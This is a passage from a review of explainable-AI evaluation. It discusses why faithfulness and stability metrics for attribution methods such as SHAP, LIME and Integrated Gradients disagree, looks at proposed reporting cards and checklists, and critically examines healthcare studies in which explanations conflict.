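A 2025 review by Dembinsky and colleagues still listed both toolkits, but that is not evidence that developers maintain them or that practitioners use them. A lender considering either one should check the date of its latest release and record the version and settings with every score, because a change in the defaults could change the score.

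### Which metrics can settle a conflict

Deletion and infidelity can settle a conflict about a prediction if both explanations describe the effect of the same replacement. In the loan example, this takes only one extra run of the model. Replacing the default with a typical applicant's value lowers the probability of denial from 0.80 to 0.50, so the default counted against the applicant and explanation B is wrong about that comparison. If the features interacted, the effect of the default would depend on the other features, and the lender would have to test several groups of them.

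If the two explanations use different replacement values, each may do best on a test that uses its own values. The lender therefore has to decide, before running the test, which comparison matters to the applicant, because choosing the test afterwards would amount to choosing the explanation the lender prefers.

Retraining and synthetic data can help a lender choose a method in advance, but they cannot settle a conflict between explanations for one applicant. A method that explains 90% of synthetic cases correctly may be wrong about her, and her case may not resemble those cases. Randomisation checks can rule out a method whose explanations don't depend on the model. If one of two conflicting methods fails such a check, the lender has good reason to discard its explanation, but the other could still be wrong.

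Nineteen papers use agreement with other methods as a metric, but for the reasons given earlier, such agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is reliable. $R(x)$, the earlier score for agreement across models, can likewise indicate that an explanation may be unreliable but can't establish that it is reliable.

Stability metrics, including the ERI, can signal a problem with an explanation but can't show that it is correct. Reversing the sign of every attribution leaves the drift unchanged, so an explanation in which the default hurt the applicant would get the same ERI as its exact opposite. A low score is a reason to rerun the method with more samples, and then to check whether the model itself behaves differently for applicants who are almost identical.

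## Why reliability metrics conflict, and proposals for a common standard

If a lender scores two conflicting explanations with different reliability metrics, the metrics may rank them in opposite orders. Changing one setting of a single metric can also reverse the ranking.

### One model, two baselines

For the model $f=3x_1+2x_2$ with inputs $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, the vanilla gradient gives the features scores of 3 and 2, which ranks $x_1$ first. Gradient\*Input gives them scores of 3 and 4, which ranks $x_2$ first. A deletion test replaces the top-ranked feature first, so which ranking scores better depends on the replacement value.

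| Replacement values | Fall from replacing $x_1$ | Fall from replacing $x_2$ | Deletion area, gradient | Deletion area, Gradient\*Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 3 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| The averages, 0 and 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

A smaller area is better, so Gradient\*Input scores better with zeros and the gradient scores better with averages. Both results are valid, because $x_2$ contributes a lot compared with having none of it, but little compared with a typical case, where its value is 1.5.

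In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) derive a more general version of this result for linear models. Gradient\*Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and a related masking method score best when the test replaces features with zeros, while the gradient and SmoothGrad score best when it adds random noise. Noise changes the output by the noise times the feature's weight, regardless of the feature's original value, so only the weights matter. The researchers also scored more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image network and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on the baseline.

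### The problem of unnatural inputs

The insertion test gave much steadier rankings across 11 baselines, but Picard and colleagues think this stability is misleading. The test starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, which looks nothing like the photographs the network was trained on. Methods that quickly restore something recognisable do well whichever baseline the test uses. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the images were still far from normal data, while 80% of the deletion score came from steps where they were fairly close to it.

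Replacing values in tabular data can also produce unrealistic records. For example, changing a 60-year-old applicant's age to the average of 40 while keeping her 35 years of employment would imply that she started work at age five.

A good baseline should remove the information in a feature without producing unnatural inputs. None of the existing baselines that Picard and colleagues tested met both requirements. Noise and blank patches produced strange images, and gentler replacements left information behind. Filling the gap with a plausible picture from another model did not solve the problem either. The researchers therefore generated a baseline image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer at zero. This baseline improved the trade-off but has to be made separately for each network, so a standard could prescribe the procedure but not the replacement values.

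### Metrics that require different things

Two metrics can conflict even when they use the same replacement values. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for three common measures of faithfulness: infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Any two of them can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

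Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score after removing the features that an explanation names, so a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is the fall after removing all the other features, so a smaller fall is better. An example from Shanklin and colleagues, a rejected loan applicant with four problems on her record, can illustrate the conflict. A short credit history and high credit utilisation together add 4 to the model's score for denial, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of her other problems. The lender can state two reasons.

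| Reasons stated | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Short history and missed payments | 7 | 6.5 |
| Missed payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |

Removing the short history eliminates the whole joint effect of 4, so the first pair scores better on comprehensiveness. The second pair scores better on sufficiency, because keeping the short history without high utilisation preserves none of that effect.

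Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight metrics from three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They argue that the word "faithful" does not determine these choices by itself. A list of two reasons for a denial could mean that the denial depended on them or that they were enough to cause it, and whoever designs a metric has to choose one meaning. On this view, more precise measurement would not make the metrics agree.

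### How far metrics disagree in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Barr, Fatsi and colleagues at the bank Capital One studied this problem on tabular data, the kind lenders use. They trained a linear model and a neural network on each of five datasets. They explained the predictions with two versions of SHAP and with Integrated Gradients, using four baselines for each method, and added random numbers as a worst-case explanation. They then ranked all the explanations by several metrics and found little consensus among the rankings.

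In a separate test on artificial data, the researchers took explanations they knew to be correct and shuffled a growing share of them among the cases. A sound metric's score should worsen steadily as more explanations are mismatched. Only one of the three metrics did this, an ablation test that tracks the model's performance as features are scrambled in order of importance. The score of a second metric, which compares the overall shape of two sets of explanations, barely changed until half of the explanations were misplaced. The third metric, PGI, measures how far the prediction moves when the top features change slightly, and its score did not worsen steadily.

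PGI scores also depended on how many of the top features the user chose to change. On a dataset of spam emails, one baseline for Integrated Gradients scored best with up to 11 features, another with 12 to 41, and a third with more than 41. With one kind of noise, random numbers ranked above a real explanation.

For linear models, Barr and colleagues treated each feature's value times its weight as the correct explanation. This is Gradient\*Input, which is correct relative to a baseline of zero. In the example above, it gives 3 and 4, whereas the correct answer relative to the averages is 3 and 1. A metric that uses the averages as its baseline could therefore rank another explanation above their "ground truth" without being wrong. This objection does not apply to the shuffling test, because another person's explanation is poor whatever the baseline.

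More recent comparisons show partial agreement among metrics. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that interpret documents, found moderate correlations between the rankings from some faithfulness metrics. Two other metrics correlated with none of the rest and also failed to separate good explanation methods from bad ones, so some conflicts may come from metrics that measure very little. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that metrics that alter an image step by step tend to rank methods similarly to those that correlate attributions with the model's output. It warns that an evaluation using only a few metrics with similar mechanisms can be biased.

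### Testing the metrics themselves

If metrics vary in quality, researchers could try to identify the good ones. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built a tool for this called MetaQuantus. It makes changes to the input or the model and checks how a metric responds. A minor change leaves the predicted class the same, so the metric's scores should hardly move. A disruptive change alters the predicted class, so the scores should get worse. The result is the average of four numbers:

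$$\text{Meta-consistency}=\tfrac14\bigl[p_{\text{minor}}+(1-p_{\text{disruptive}})+r_{\text{minor}}+r_{\text{disruptive}}\bigr]$$

The two $p$ terms are average p-values from a statistical test that compares the metric's scores before and after each kind of change. A high p-value means the scores look much the same. The term $r_{\text{minor}}$ is the share of explanation methods that keep their rank after a minor change, and $r_{\text{disruptive}}$ is the share of scores that get worse after a disruptive one.

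Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Pixel-flipping, a form of deletion test, scored best, at 0.698. Faithfulness correlation, which resembles infidelity but uses a correlation instead of an error, scored worst, at 0.480.

The realistic range of scores is narrower than 0 to 1. The ImageNet test compared three explanation methods, so a metric that returned random numbers would give each method the same rank a third of the time and average about 0.5 on the other three terms, for a total of about 0.46. A very good metric would usually reach only about 0.88, because p-values average about 0.5 when the only change is harmless noise. Pixel-flipping is therefore roughly in the middle of the realistic range, and faithfulness correlation was barely distinguishable from random numbers on this test.

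MetaQuantus measures whether a metric behaves consistently. As Hedström and colleagues acknowledge, it can't establish that the metric measures what it is supposed to, because that would require explanations already known to be correct. Their experiments also covered only images, so a lender can't assume that the same metrics would do best on loan records.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes a more direct test, called diagnosticity. It is the probability that a metric $F$ ranks explanation $u$ above $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful:

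$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v)$$

Testing a reliability metric requires pairs of explanations for which the correct ranking is known. Random explanations are easy to generate as bad examples, but a metric that gives them low scores may still fail to show whether a SHAP or an Integrated Gradients explanation is more reliable.

### Credit for features unrelated to the outcome

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, which appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that popular explanation methods credit features unrelated to the outcome, and that faithfulness metrics give the methods higher scores for doing so. Agreement between metrics would therefore not satisfy them.

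Suppose a thermometer's reading $x_1$ equals the true temperature $y$ minus the sensor's drift $x_2$, and the drift has nothing to do with the temperature. The best model adds the drift back:

$$x_1=y-x_2,\qquad f=x_1+x_2=y$$

If every quantity is measured as a difference from its average, a temperature of 1 and a drift of 2 give a reading of −1. The marginal Shapley values are −1 for the reading and +2 for the drift, so the drift seems to be the main reason for a high temperature. Conditional Shapley values have the same problem. If temperature and drift are normally distributed with the same spread, the reading gets 0.25 and the drift gets 0.75.

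Haufe and colleagues call a feature like the drift a suppressor variable because it improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. In their more realistic example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model may need age to interpret the reading. Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give importance only to features statistically associated with the outcome. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out formulas for many popular methods on a two-feature problem, and most of the methods failed this requirement.

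A deletion test would not detect the failure. Replacing the drift with its average of 0 lowers the output from 1 to −1, so the test confirms that the drift matters. Replacing the reading raises the output from 1 to 2. The test and the attribution method both measure only how the model responds to its inputs, not how the inputs relate to the temperature.

The criticism is decisive against using explanations to learn about the world, but weaker against using them to find out what drove a model's output, because the output does depend on the drift. However, audits often need more than faithfulness. If an explanation gives weight to sex in a hiring model, the model may be favouring one sex, or it may be using sex to correct another feature. Haufe and colleagues point out that the attribution alone does not distinguish between the two.

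One six-step proposal calls for researchers to establish what users need to know, then define the problem formally, and only then design methods and test them on data with known answers. Robustness comes last, so a standard built from existing metrics would start near the end of the process.

### The XAI Evaluation Card

Other researchers have tried to standardise how people report metrics. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed 11 surveys of explainable AI (XAI) and found the same gaps repeatedly. Researchers had introduced metrics without saying which property each one measured, in what context its results held, or how it related to other metrics. Many metrics had no published code or sensitivity tests.

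Their XAI Evaluation Card, released in May 2026, has 12 fields for anyone proposing a metric. They filled one in for the deletion test:

| Field | What it records | Entry for the deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| Metric name | A unique name | Deletion area under the curve |
| Target properties | What the metric measures | Faithfulness |
| Grounding level | Whether it uses a technical test, ordinary users or domain experts | Technical test |
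| Evaluation context | Models, data and type of explanation | Local attributions for images and text |
| Assumptions | What must hold for the score to be meaningful | The replacement values do not artificially break the model |
| Implementation | Whether code is available, and where | Yes, with a link |
| Validation evidence | Sensitivity, stability, related metrics and cost | Very sensitive to replacement values; moderate to high cost |
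| Gaming risk | How a method could score well without being better | Choose features whose removal makes the input look unnatural |
| Known failure cases | When the score misleads | Highly correlated features |
| Relationship to other metrics | Known agreements and conflicts | Often used with insertion; may conflict with faithfulness correlation |
| Disagreement handling | Which property takes priority, and why | Prefer deletion to insertion when the user needs to find necessary features |
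| Limitations | When not to use the metric | Not on its own, because of unnatural inputs |

The gaming field is useful because it requires authors to describe how their own metric could be gamed. In the example, a method could select pixels whose removal confuses the network and so appear to have found the reasons for its prediction. The disagreement field requires authors to commit to a priority, though they cannot foresee every use of their metric. A lender would still have to decide whether necessary features are what an applicant needs to know.

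The template has no field for the formula or for whether a high score is good. This matters even in the example, where the card treats a higher score as better, although a smaller deletion area is normally better. The card describes a method gaming the test by getting a high score, and says that correlated features make the score "artificially low despite a good explanation". A reader who applied the usual definition would get both warnings backwards. The linked code may settle the question, but one more field would be simpler.

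### The ten-item attribution checklist

The card documents a metric, whereas the checklist that Sarpong and Commey published in July 2026 documents an attribution. They illustrate it with SHAP values for a credit-risk model:

| Item | What to report | Credit example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and the output being explained | Boosted trees; probability of default |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing before display | 14 columns of the credit table |
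| R3 | Baseline | 1,000 records from the training data |
| R4 | Value function or perturbation distribution | Marginal |
| R5 | Path or sampling strategy | Exact TreeSHAP calculation |
| R6 | Mathematical properties that hold or fail | Completeness and six others hold |
| R7 | Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | None, because the calculation is exact |
| R8 | Randomisation checks | Similarity below 0.1 with random weights |
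| R9 | At least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| R10 | Known problems that may apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Someone with the model and data could use these entries to find out why another analyst got different SHAP values. Items R1 to R5 cover most of the differences in settings that cause methods to conflict.

However, the credit example does not fully comply with the checklist. R9 requires a faithfulness metric and a stability metric, but the example gives only the first, infidelity. The entry for R7 is also too optimistic. The calculation is exact for the 1,000 chosen records, but another 1,000 would give somewhat different SHAP values, so the lender should report that variation too.

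The infidelity of 0.012 looks tiny because it is an average squared error, so readers also need help interpreting it. If the output is a probability, the typical error is the square root, about 0.11, or 11 percentage points. That could matter a great deal to an applicant near the cut-off. The checklist requires the number but sets no threshold for it.

Both documents are proposals, and their effect depends on whether journals, companies or regulators adopt them. Sarpong and Commey say theirs is not "a community-ratified standard". Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest starting with workshops, adding the card to conferences' existing reproducibility checklists, and eventually having reviewers require it. They would let language models fill in factual fields but leave judgements, such as gaming risk, to the authors. Model cards, which describe a model's performance and intended use, are an encouraging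 precedent because many developers already publish them.

### What existing standards and guidelines provide

Official bodies have supported explainability for years. Dembinsky and colleagues note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the European Union's expert group on AI both consider it a crucial part of trustworthy AI. But that shared goal doesn't determine which test to use or what should replace a deleted feature.

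Haufe and colleagues examined several more specific efforts, including a pre-standard on explainability from DIN, the German standards institute, and assessment guidelines from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, and judged them too abstract to guide the use of explanations in particular cases. They also quote the proposal for the EU's AI Act, which requires that people deploying a high-risk system be able to "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". A lender could offer either the gradient or Integrated Gradients as a way to meet that requirement, even when the two methods give a feature opposite signs.

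### The case for a common score

Dembinsky and colleagues report frequent calls for unified evaluation standards, mainly so that people can compare explanations and judge whether they are good enough. If two companies report deletion scores of 0.38 and 0.60 without using common settings, readers can tell little about whose explanations are better. With a fixed test, an auditor could check a reported score by rerunning the calculation, and a hospital or lender could write a minimum score into a contract.

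A common score would also make it harder for vendors to pick the test that favors their method. In the example with $f=3x_1+2x_2$, a vendor selling Gradient\*Input could publish the test that replaces inputs with zeros, and a vendor selling the gradient could publish the one that uses averages. Each could truthfully advertise the better score. If a standard fixed the replacement values in advance, only one of them could do so.

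Choosing the values is difficult because the right comparison depends on the purpose of the explanation. For the applicant with four problems, Shapley values split the joint effect of 4 equally between short credit history and high utilisation, giving each 2. A notice with two reasons would therefore list missed payments (3) and inquiries (2.5). But correcting the utilisation record alone would lower her score for denial by 4, more than correcting either listed item. If that record contained an error, nothing in the notice would lead her to check it.

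Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. Suppose the model imposes a penalty if either of two problems is present, and the applicant has both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of a notice does not determine how to treat interactions between features.

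It does settle some other choices. A denial notice explains why the lender rejected the applicant, so they argue for comparing her with someone near the approval threshold rather than with an exceptionally strong applicant. The dependence on purpose is therefore a good argument against using one score for every explanation, but a weaker one against a standard for a single, well-defined use.

Developers could game even a narrow standard. Shanklin and colleagues cite *DeepFaith*, which combines ten faithfulness metrics in a common framework for training an explainer. Such training may produce better explanations, but a high score on those metrics would no longer be independent evidence of their quality. Auditors could make gaming harder by testing with replacement values that the developer had not seen, as long as those values still suited the purpose.

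A standard could also lock in a poor measure. A standards body could reasonably have adopted faithfulness correlation when it was introduced in 2020, three years before MetaQuantus gave it a score close to that of random numbers. Standards can change, but companies that have built their systems and contracts around a score have reason to resist replacing it. Haufe and colleagues' criticism adds to this concern, because if a test rewards explanations for crediting suppressor variables, applying it consistently would not correct the error.

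### Standard reporting without a standard score

One compromise is to standardise what people report but leave the choice of metric open. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the choices behind an evaluation and the reasons for them. A lender, for example, would state whom it compared the applicant with, how it altered her record, what change in the output counted as success, and why these choices suited a denial notice. The card and the checklist could supply much of the format.

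This approach fits the current evidence better than a universal score does because it shows where metrics conflict and can accommodate explanations with different purposes. Its main weakness is that it does not prevent selective reporting. A lender could try 20 combinations of metric and baseline, fully disclose only the most flattering one, and write a plausible justification afterwards.

Requiring lenders to record their choices before seeing any results would address that. So would requiring them to report every metric they tried, which would also follow Sarpong and Commey's advice to use several different metrics and disclose any disagreements between them. An auditor would need access to the lender's records to enforce either rule.

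Some minimum tests could apply whatever the purpose. An explanation is useless to an applicant, an auditor or a developer if it stays the same when the model's weights are randomized, or if its main reason changes every time the software runs. These tests still need a cut-off for how much similarity or variation is acceptable, but people with different purposes are more likely to agree on what to reject than on which explanation is best.

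## Conflicting explanations and reporting norms in healthcare

It should be easier to agree on a reporting standard for explanations in medicine than for explanations in general, because clinicians can say what they need an explanation for. Researchers have documented conflicting explanations of predictions about diabetes, lung cancer, liver disease and breast tumours. They have also tested whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions, and one group has drafted a checklist for medical studies.

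### Three rankings of blood pressure

Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, combined two sets of US health records to predict diabetes. About 100,000 records contained clinical measurements such as blood glucose, and 253,680 came from a telephone survey about health and lifestyle. The model combined a random forest with two kinds of boosted trees. The researchers ranked its 12 features with three methods, and some of the ranks differed greatly:

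| Feature | SHAP | LIME | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure (survey) | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Hypertension (clinical records) | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| Heart disease | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Vegetable consumption | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Smoking | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Kishore and Navaneethan attribute the first row to interactions between features. In their account, SHAP's score for high blood pressure includes its combined effect with high cholesterol and hypertension, while LIME's linear model does not capture that effect. Permutation importance is low because the model can recover much of the scrambled information from the other two features.

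These mechanisms are real, but hypertension cannot have had the effects the paper attributes to it. Self-reported high blood pressure came only from the survey, and diagnosed hypertension came only from the clinical records. The researchers filled each gap with a constant, so no patient has real values for both. The model could not learn how the two interact or use one in place of the other. High cholesterol also came from the survey, so it could still have interacted with self-reported high blood pressure or substituted for it.

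Permutation scrambles one feature and leaves the others intact, so the correlation between vegetable consumption and other healthy habits, such as exercise, should lower the permutation rank of vegetables, as the paper says correlation does for blood pressure. The paper instead says vegetables rank high because of this correlation, since scrambling vegetable consumption disrupts the whole cluster of habits.

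Permutation importance was also close to zero for blood glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar that doctors use to diagnose diabetes. The paper explains that about 72% of patients had the same filled-in value, so scrambling changed nothing. That can't be the full explanation, because scrambling would replace most of the real values with the filled-in one and give real values to many survey patients, changing the figure for nearly half of all patients. A doctor who trusted this ranking would conclude that blood sugar hardly matters in diabetes.

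The overall correlations are weak evidence of conflict. SHAP had a rank correlation of −0.46 with permutation importance and 0.24 with LIME, and the correlation between LIME and permutation importance was 0.15. With only 12 features, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.58 to be statistically significant, so none of these is. The paper also reports the highest correlation inconsistently, as 0.2417 in the abstract and results but 0.1086 in the introduction. The p-value given with 0.2417 is 0.737, which fits a correlation of 0.1086 and suggests that the researchers updated the correlation but not the p-value.

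Kishore and Navaneethan propose showing doctors both the SHAP and permutation rankings and flagging any feature whose ranks differ by more than three places. In their test, this flagged 10 of the 12 features for every patient without blood-sugar measurements, or about 72% of patients. A warning that appears for nearly every feature will not help a doctor decide which ones to question. The SHAP values would also come from the random forest alone, although the doctor would see the combined model's prediction. One table in the paper gives the random forest a negative weight. With that weight, a feature that raised the forest's prediction could lower the patient's final risk score.

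### Explanations that change with the training data or the model

Few people in a general population have any particular disease, so developers often train models on a sample with a higher proportion of cases. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, studied how this affects explanations. They used UK primary-care records of 8,412 people with lung cancer and 1,390,070 without it. They trained three kinds of model on sets of 13,460 patients, with the number of cancer cases ranging from 82 to 6,730 (half the set).

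For one patient with lung cancer, LIME gave age a weight of 0.15 in the boosted-tree model trained on balanced data and 0.01 in the one trained on data with the original proportions. The SHAP value for smoking was 0.16 in the first model and 0.05 in the second. Across 100 patients, rank agreement between the top-ten lists from balanced and original training data was below 10% for both LIME and SHAP.

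These explanations describe two different models, so both may be faithful. The boosted-tree model trained on 82 cases had learned an erratic relationship between age and cancer, which a weight near zero could fairly describe. The experiment also can't separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having few cases, because the training set stayed the same size while the number of cases fell from 6,730 to 82. A model trained on all the available training records would have had the same imbalance but 6,730 cases to learn from.

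Balanced training inflates the predicted probabilities, as Rai and colleagues acknowledge. This changes what an attribution means. Suppose smoking raises the balanced model's output by 0.16, from 50% to 66%. After correction for the true share of cases in these records, that is a rise from about 0.6% to 1.2%. A doctor who read the SHAP value as 16 percentage points of actual risk would overstate the increase by a factor of nearly 30.

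In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, Alalawi (2026) trained five models on the same blood tests from 615 people, only 75 of whom had liver disease, to distinguish healthy people from those with hepatitis, fibrosis or cirrhosis. SHAP rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 between tree-based models, but at only 0.52 to 0.57 between those models and a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a smooth boundary. As in the earlier comparisons of trees with linear models, explanations agreed more between models of the same kind.

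Alalawi also counted how many features SHAP's and LIME's top fives shared, and found between one and four. The average was 4.0 for the random forest but 2.5 for logistic regression, only slightly more than the two or so that two random lists of five from 12 features would share. Some disagreement between SHAP and LIME is expected, because the SHAP ranking covered many patients and all stages of disease, whereas each LIME explanation covered one typical patient.

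SHAP and LIME may conflict even on cholinesterase, the study's clearest case of agreement. This enzyme, whose level falls as the liver fails, was in SHAP's top five features for all five models and in LIME's top five for cirrhosis in the three tree-based models. But in those three, LIME counted the patient's cholinesterase as evidence against cirrhosis. The SHAP ranking used absolute values, so it does not show whether SHAP agreed on the direction.

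### Heat maps of breast tumours

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification* (Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, 2022) compared explanations of a network that classified tumours in mammograms as benign or malignant. The network correctly classified 54 of the 56 test images. The researchers used LIME, SHAP and RISE to explain its predictions. RISE hides random parts of an image many times and credits the pixels that were visible when the network's score was high. For each mammogram, the researchers took LIME's six most important regions and the same number of top pixels from the other two methods.

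LIME and RISE shared 28% of these pixels on average, LIME and SHAP 25%, and RISE and SHAP 22%. Only 9.5% were common to all three. How serious this disagreement is depends on how much of the image each list covered. If each covered a quarter of the image, lists of randomly chosen pixels would also share 25% on average.

Two radiologists then scored the explanations of ten mammograms from 0 (completely different from their own opinion) to 3 (complete agreement). Neither gave any explanation a 3. Their total scores, out of a possible 30, were:

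| Method | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 4 |
| RISE | 11 | 4 |
| SHAP | 6 | 7 |

Rafferty and colleagues conclude that RISE did best, but this is based on the first radiologist's assessment. The second preferred SHAP, and both found all three methods poor. The heat maps picked out fragments of the tumour along with many irrelevant areas, and did not reflect the features radiologists use, such as the shape and margins of a mass.

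The study treats the radiologists' opinions as the medical truth. Comparing a heat map with those opinions is a sound way to judge whether it would help a radiologist, but it doesn't show whether the heat map is faithful to the network. All three methods sometimes highlighted the background, usually in the same mammograms. Because the network was so accurate, Rafferty and colleagues assumed that the methods were at fault, and they acknowledge that this is an assumption. But the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" was accurate too. When all three methods highlight the background of the same image, the network may be using it. Altering the background and running the network again would test this directly.

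### What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The table covers the studies that measured each outcome directly. Safety here means whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept a wrong prediction.

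| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for decisions probably overstate the benefit of explanations, because the review accepted comparisons with clinicians who had no AI. In one of its examples, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The prediction accounted for nearly all the improvement, and the 0.8 points added by the heat map were not statistically significant.

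The only study in the review's low-bias group that tested a system in real time found even less change. In it, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps during their normal work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

More explanation can also make decisions worse. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy, but did not affect trust. Clinicians may not notice when they have misunderstood an explanation. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists who saw six kinds of output, how well they understood it often differed from how well they said they did.

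The safety results matter most for conflicting explanations, since at least one of two conflicting explanations may be misleading. In one study, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even on cases it had misclassified. In another, explanations raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. The two studies with positive results used explanations designed to prevent over-reliance. One design deliberately slowed clinicians down, and the other presented contrasting explanations, similar to the dissenting explanations in the hotel-review experiment.

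Six studies are too few to estimate how often explanations cause harm, and the evidence as a whole is weak. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. Thirty-three of the studies (65%) included ten or fewer clinicians. A hospital that wants to know whether explanations help should compare the same AI with and without them, and include cases where the AI is wrong.

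### What medical studies report about their explanations

Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 62 studies published between 2018 and 2025. They call their review a meta-analysis, but the studies differed too much for them to pool the effects, so they counted what each study had reported:

| Reported in the study | Number of studies | Share |
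|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of explanations | 16 | 26% |
| Qualitative case studies | 12 | 19% |
| Consistency of explanations | 10 | 16% |
| Trust or agreement scores from people | 9 | 15% |
| Overlap between heat maps and marked regions | 6 | 10% |

Only 18 studies (29%) reported involving clinicians in development or evaluation. According to the review's abstract, no research had evaluated fidelity, clinicians' trust or usability in real-world settings. This is hard to reconcile with the table unless "real-world" excludes nearly every study in it. Barki, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) repeat the abstract's claim in *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, citing the review but not mentioning the 16 studies that reported fidelity.

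Abbas and colleagues also found that trust scores were 12 to 18 percentage points higher in studies that combined accurate models with explanation fidelity of at least 0.85. They take this as a sign that better explanations increase confidence. But by their own count only nine studies reported trust or agreement scores, and fidelity scores from different metrics are not comparable.

Cancer research looks no better. Barki and colleagues cite a review by Mohamed and colleagues of 69 studies, 83% of which did not involve clinicians and 87% of which did not rigorously assess their explanations.

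Even studies that report a property under the same name may have measured different things. Abbas and colleagues use "consistency" for stability under slight changes to the input, while Rai and colleagues use it for similarity between models trained on different proportions of cases. A hospital comparing two products on "consistency" would need to know which one each vendor had tested.

### The CLIX-M checklist

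A checklist published in June 2025 could reduce this confusion. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, developed it from earlier research and a qualitative study at the Australian e-Health Research Centre. Some of them had already published a benchmark of explanations for clinical prediction models, whose title describes popular methods as "untrustworthy but could be useful". The checklist has 14 items in four groups:

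| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Purpose | 1. Purpose of the explanations |
| Clinical attributes | 2. Domain relevance; 3. Reasonableness; 4. Actionability |
| Decision attributes | 5. Correctness; 6. Confidence; 7. Consistency; 8. Robustness; 9. Causal validity |
| Model attributes | 10. Narrative reasoning; 11. Bias and fairness; 12. Troubleshooting; 13. Interpretation; 14. Limitations |

For each item, the checklist specifies where in a paper to report it and whether it applies to developing a system, testing it in a clinic, or both. Clinicians rate the three clinical attributes on four-point scales, for example from "very incoherent" to "very coherent". Brankovic and colleagues recommend using several experts and keeping the three ratings separate, because a total would mix different qualities.

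**Correctness** is the share of explanations that match a known answer. For images, one suggested measure is the overlap between the highlighted region $H$ and the region $G$ that an expert has marked:

$$\text{Overlap}=\frac{|H\cap G|}{|H\cup G|}$$

If a heat map highlights 100 pixels and a radiologist marks 50, with 40 in both sets, the overlap is 40/110, or 0.36. Like other comparisons with human markings, this measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

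**Confidence** is how certain the explanation is. Brankovic and colleagues suggest recalculating each feature's importance on many random samples of the data, or retraining the model with different random seeds, and reporting the range of results. Both procedures produce intervals for a feature's importance across all patients. A doctor looking at one patient's explanation would need a different interval, for instance from repeated LIME runs on that patient's record. Retraining also measures how much explanations vary between models, which differs from uncertainty about the model in use.

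**Consistency** has three parts: how much the explanation changes with the method's settings, whether methods agree on the important features across a group of patients, and whether they agree on the direction of each feature's effect for individual patients. The last two use the feature and sign agreement measures from the disagreement research. The sign agreement measure would have shown whether SHAP and LIME agreed on the direction of cholinesterase's effect. The checklist sets no minimum score, so a developer could report high agreement by comparing two closely related methods, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad.

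Low agreement may also overstate how much the methods conflict. Brankovic and colleagues give the example of breathing rate and oxygen flow. If one method picks the first and another picks the second, feature agreement treats this as a conflict, although both measurements point to a breathing problem. Grouping related measurements before comparing the methods would avoid this.

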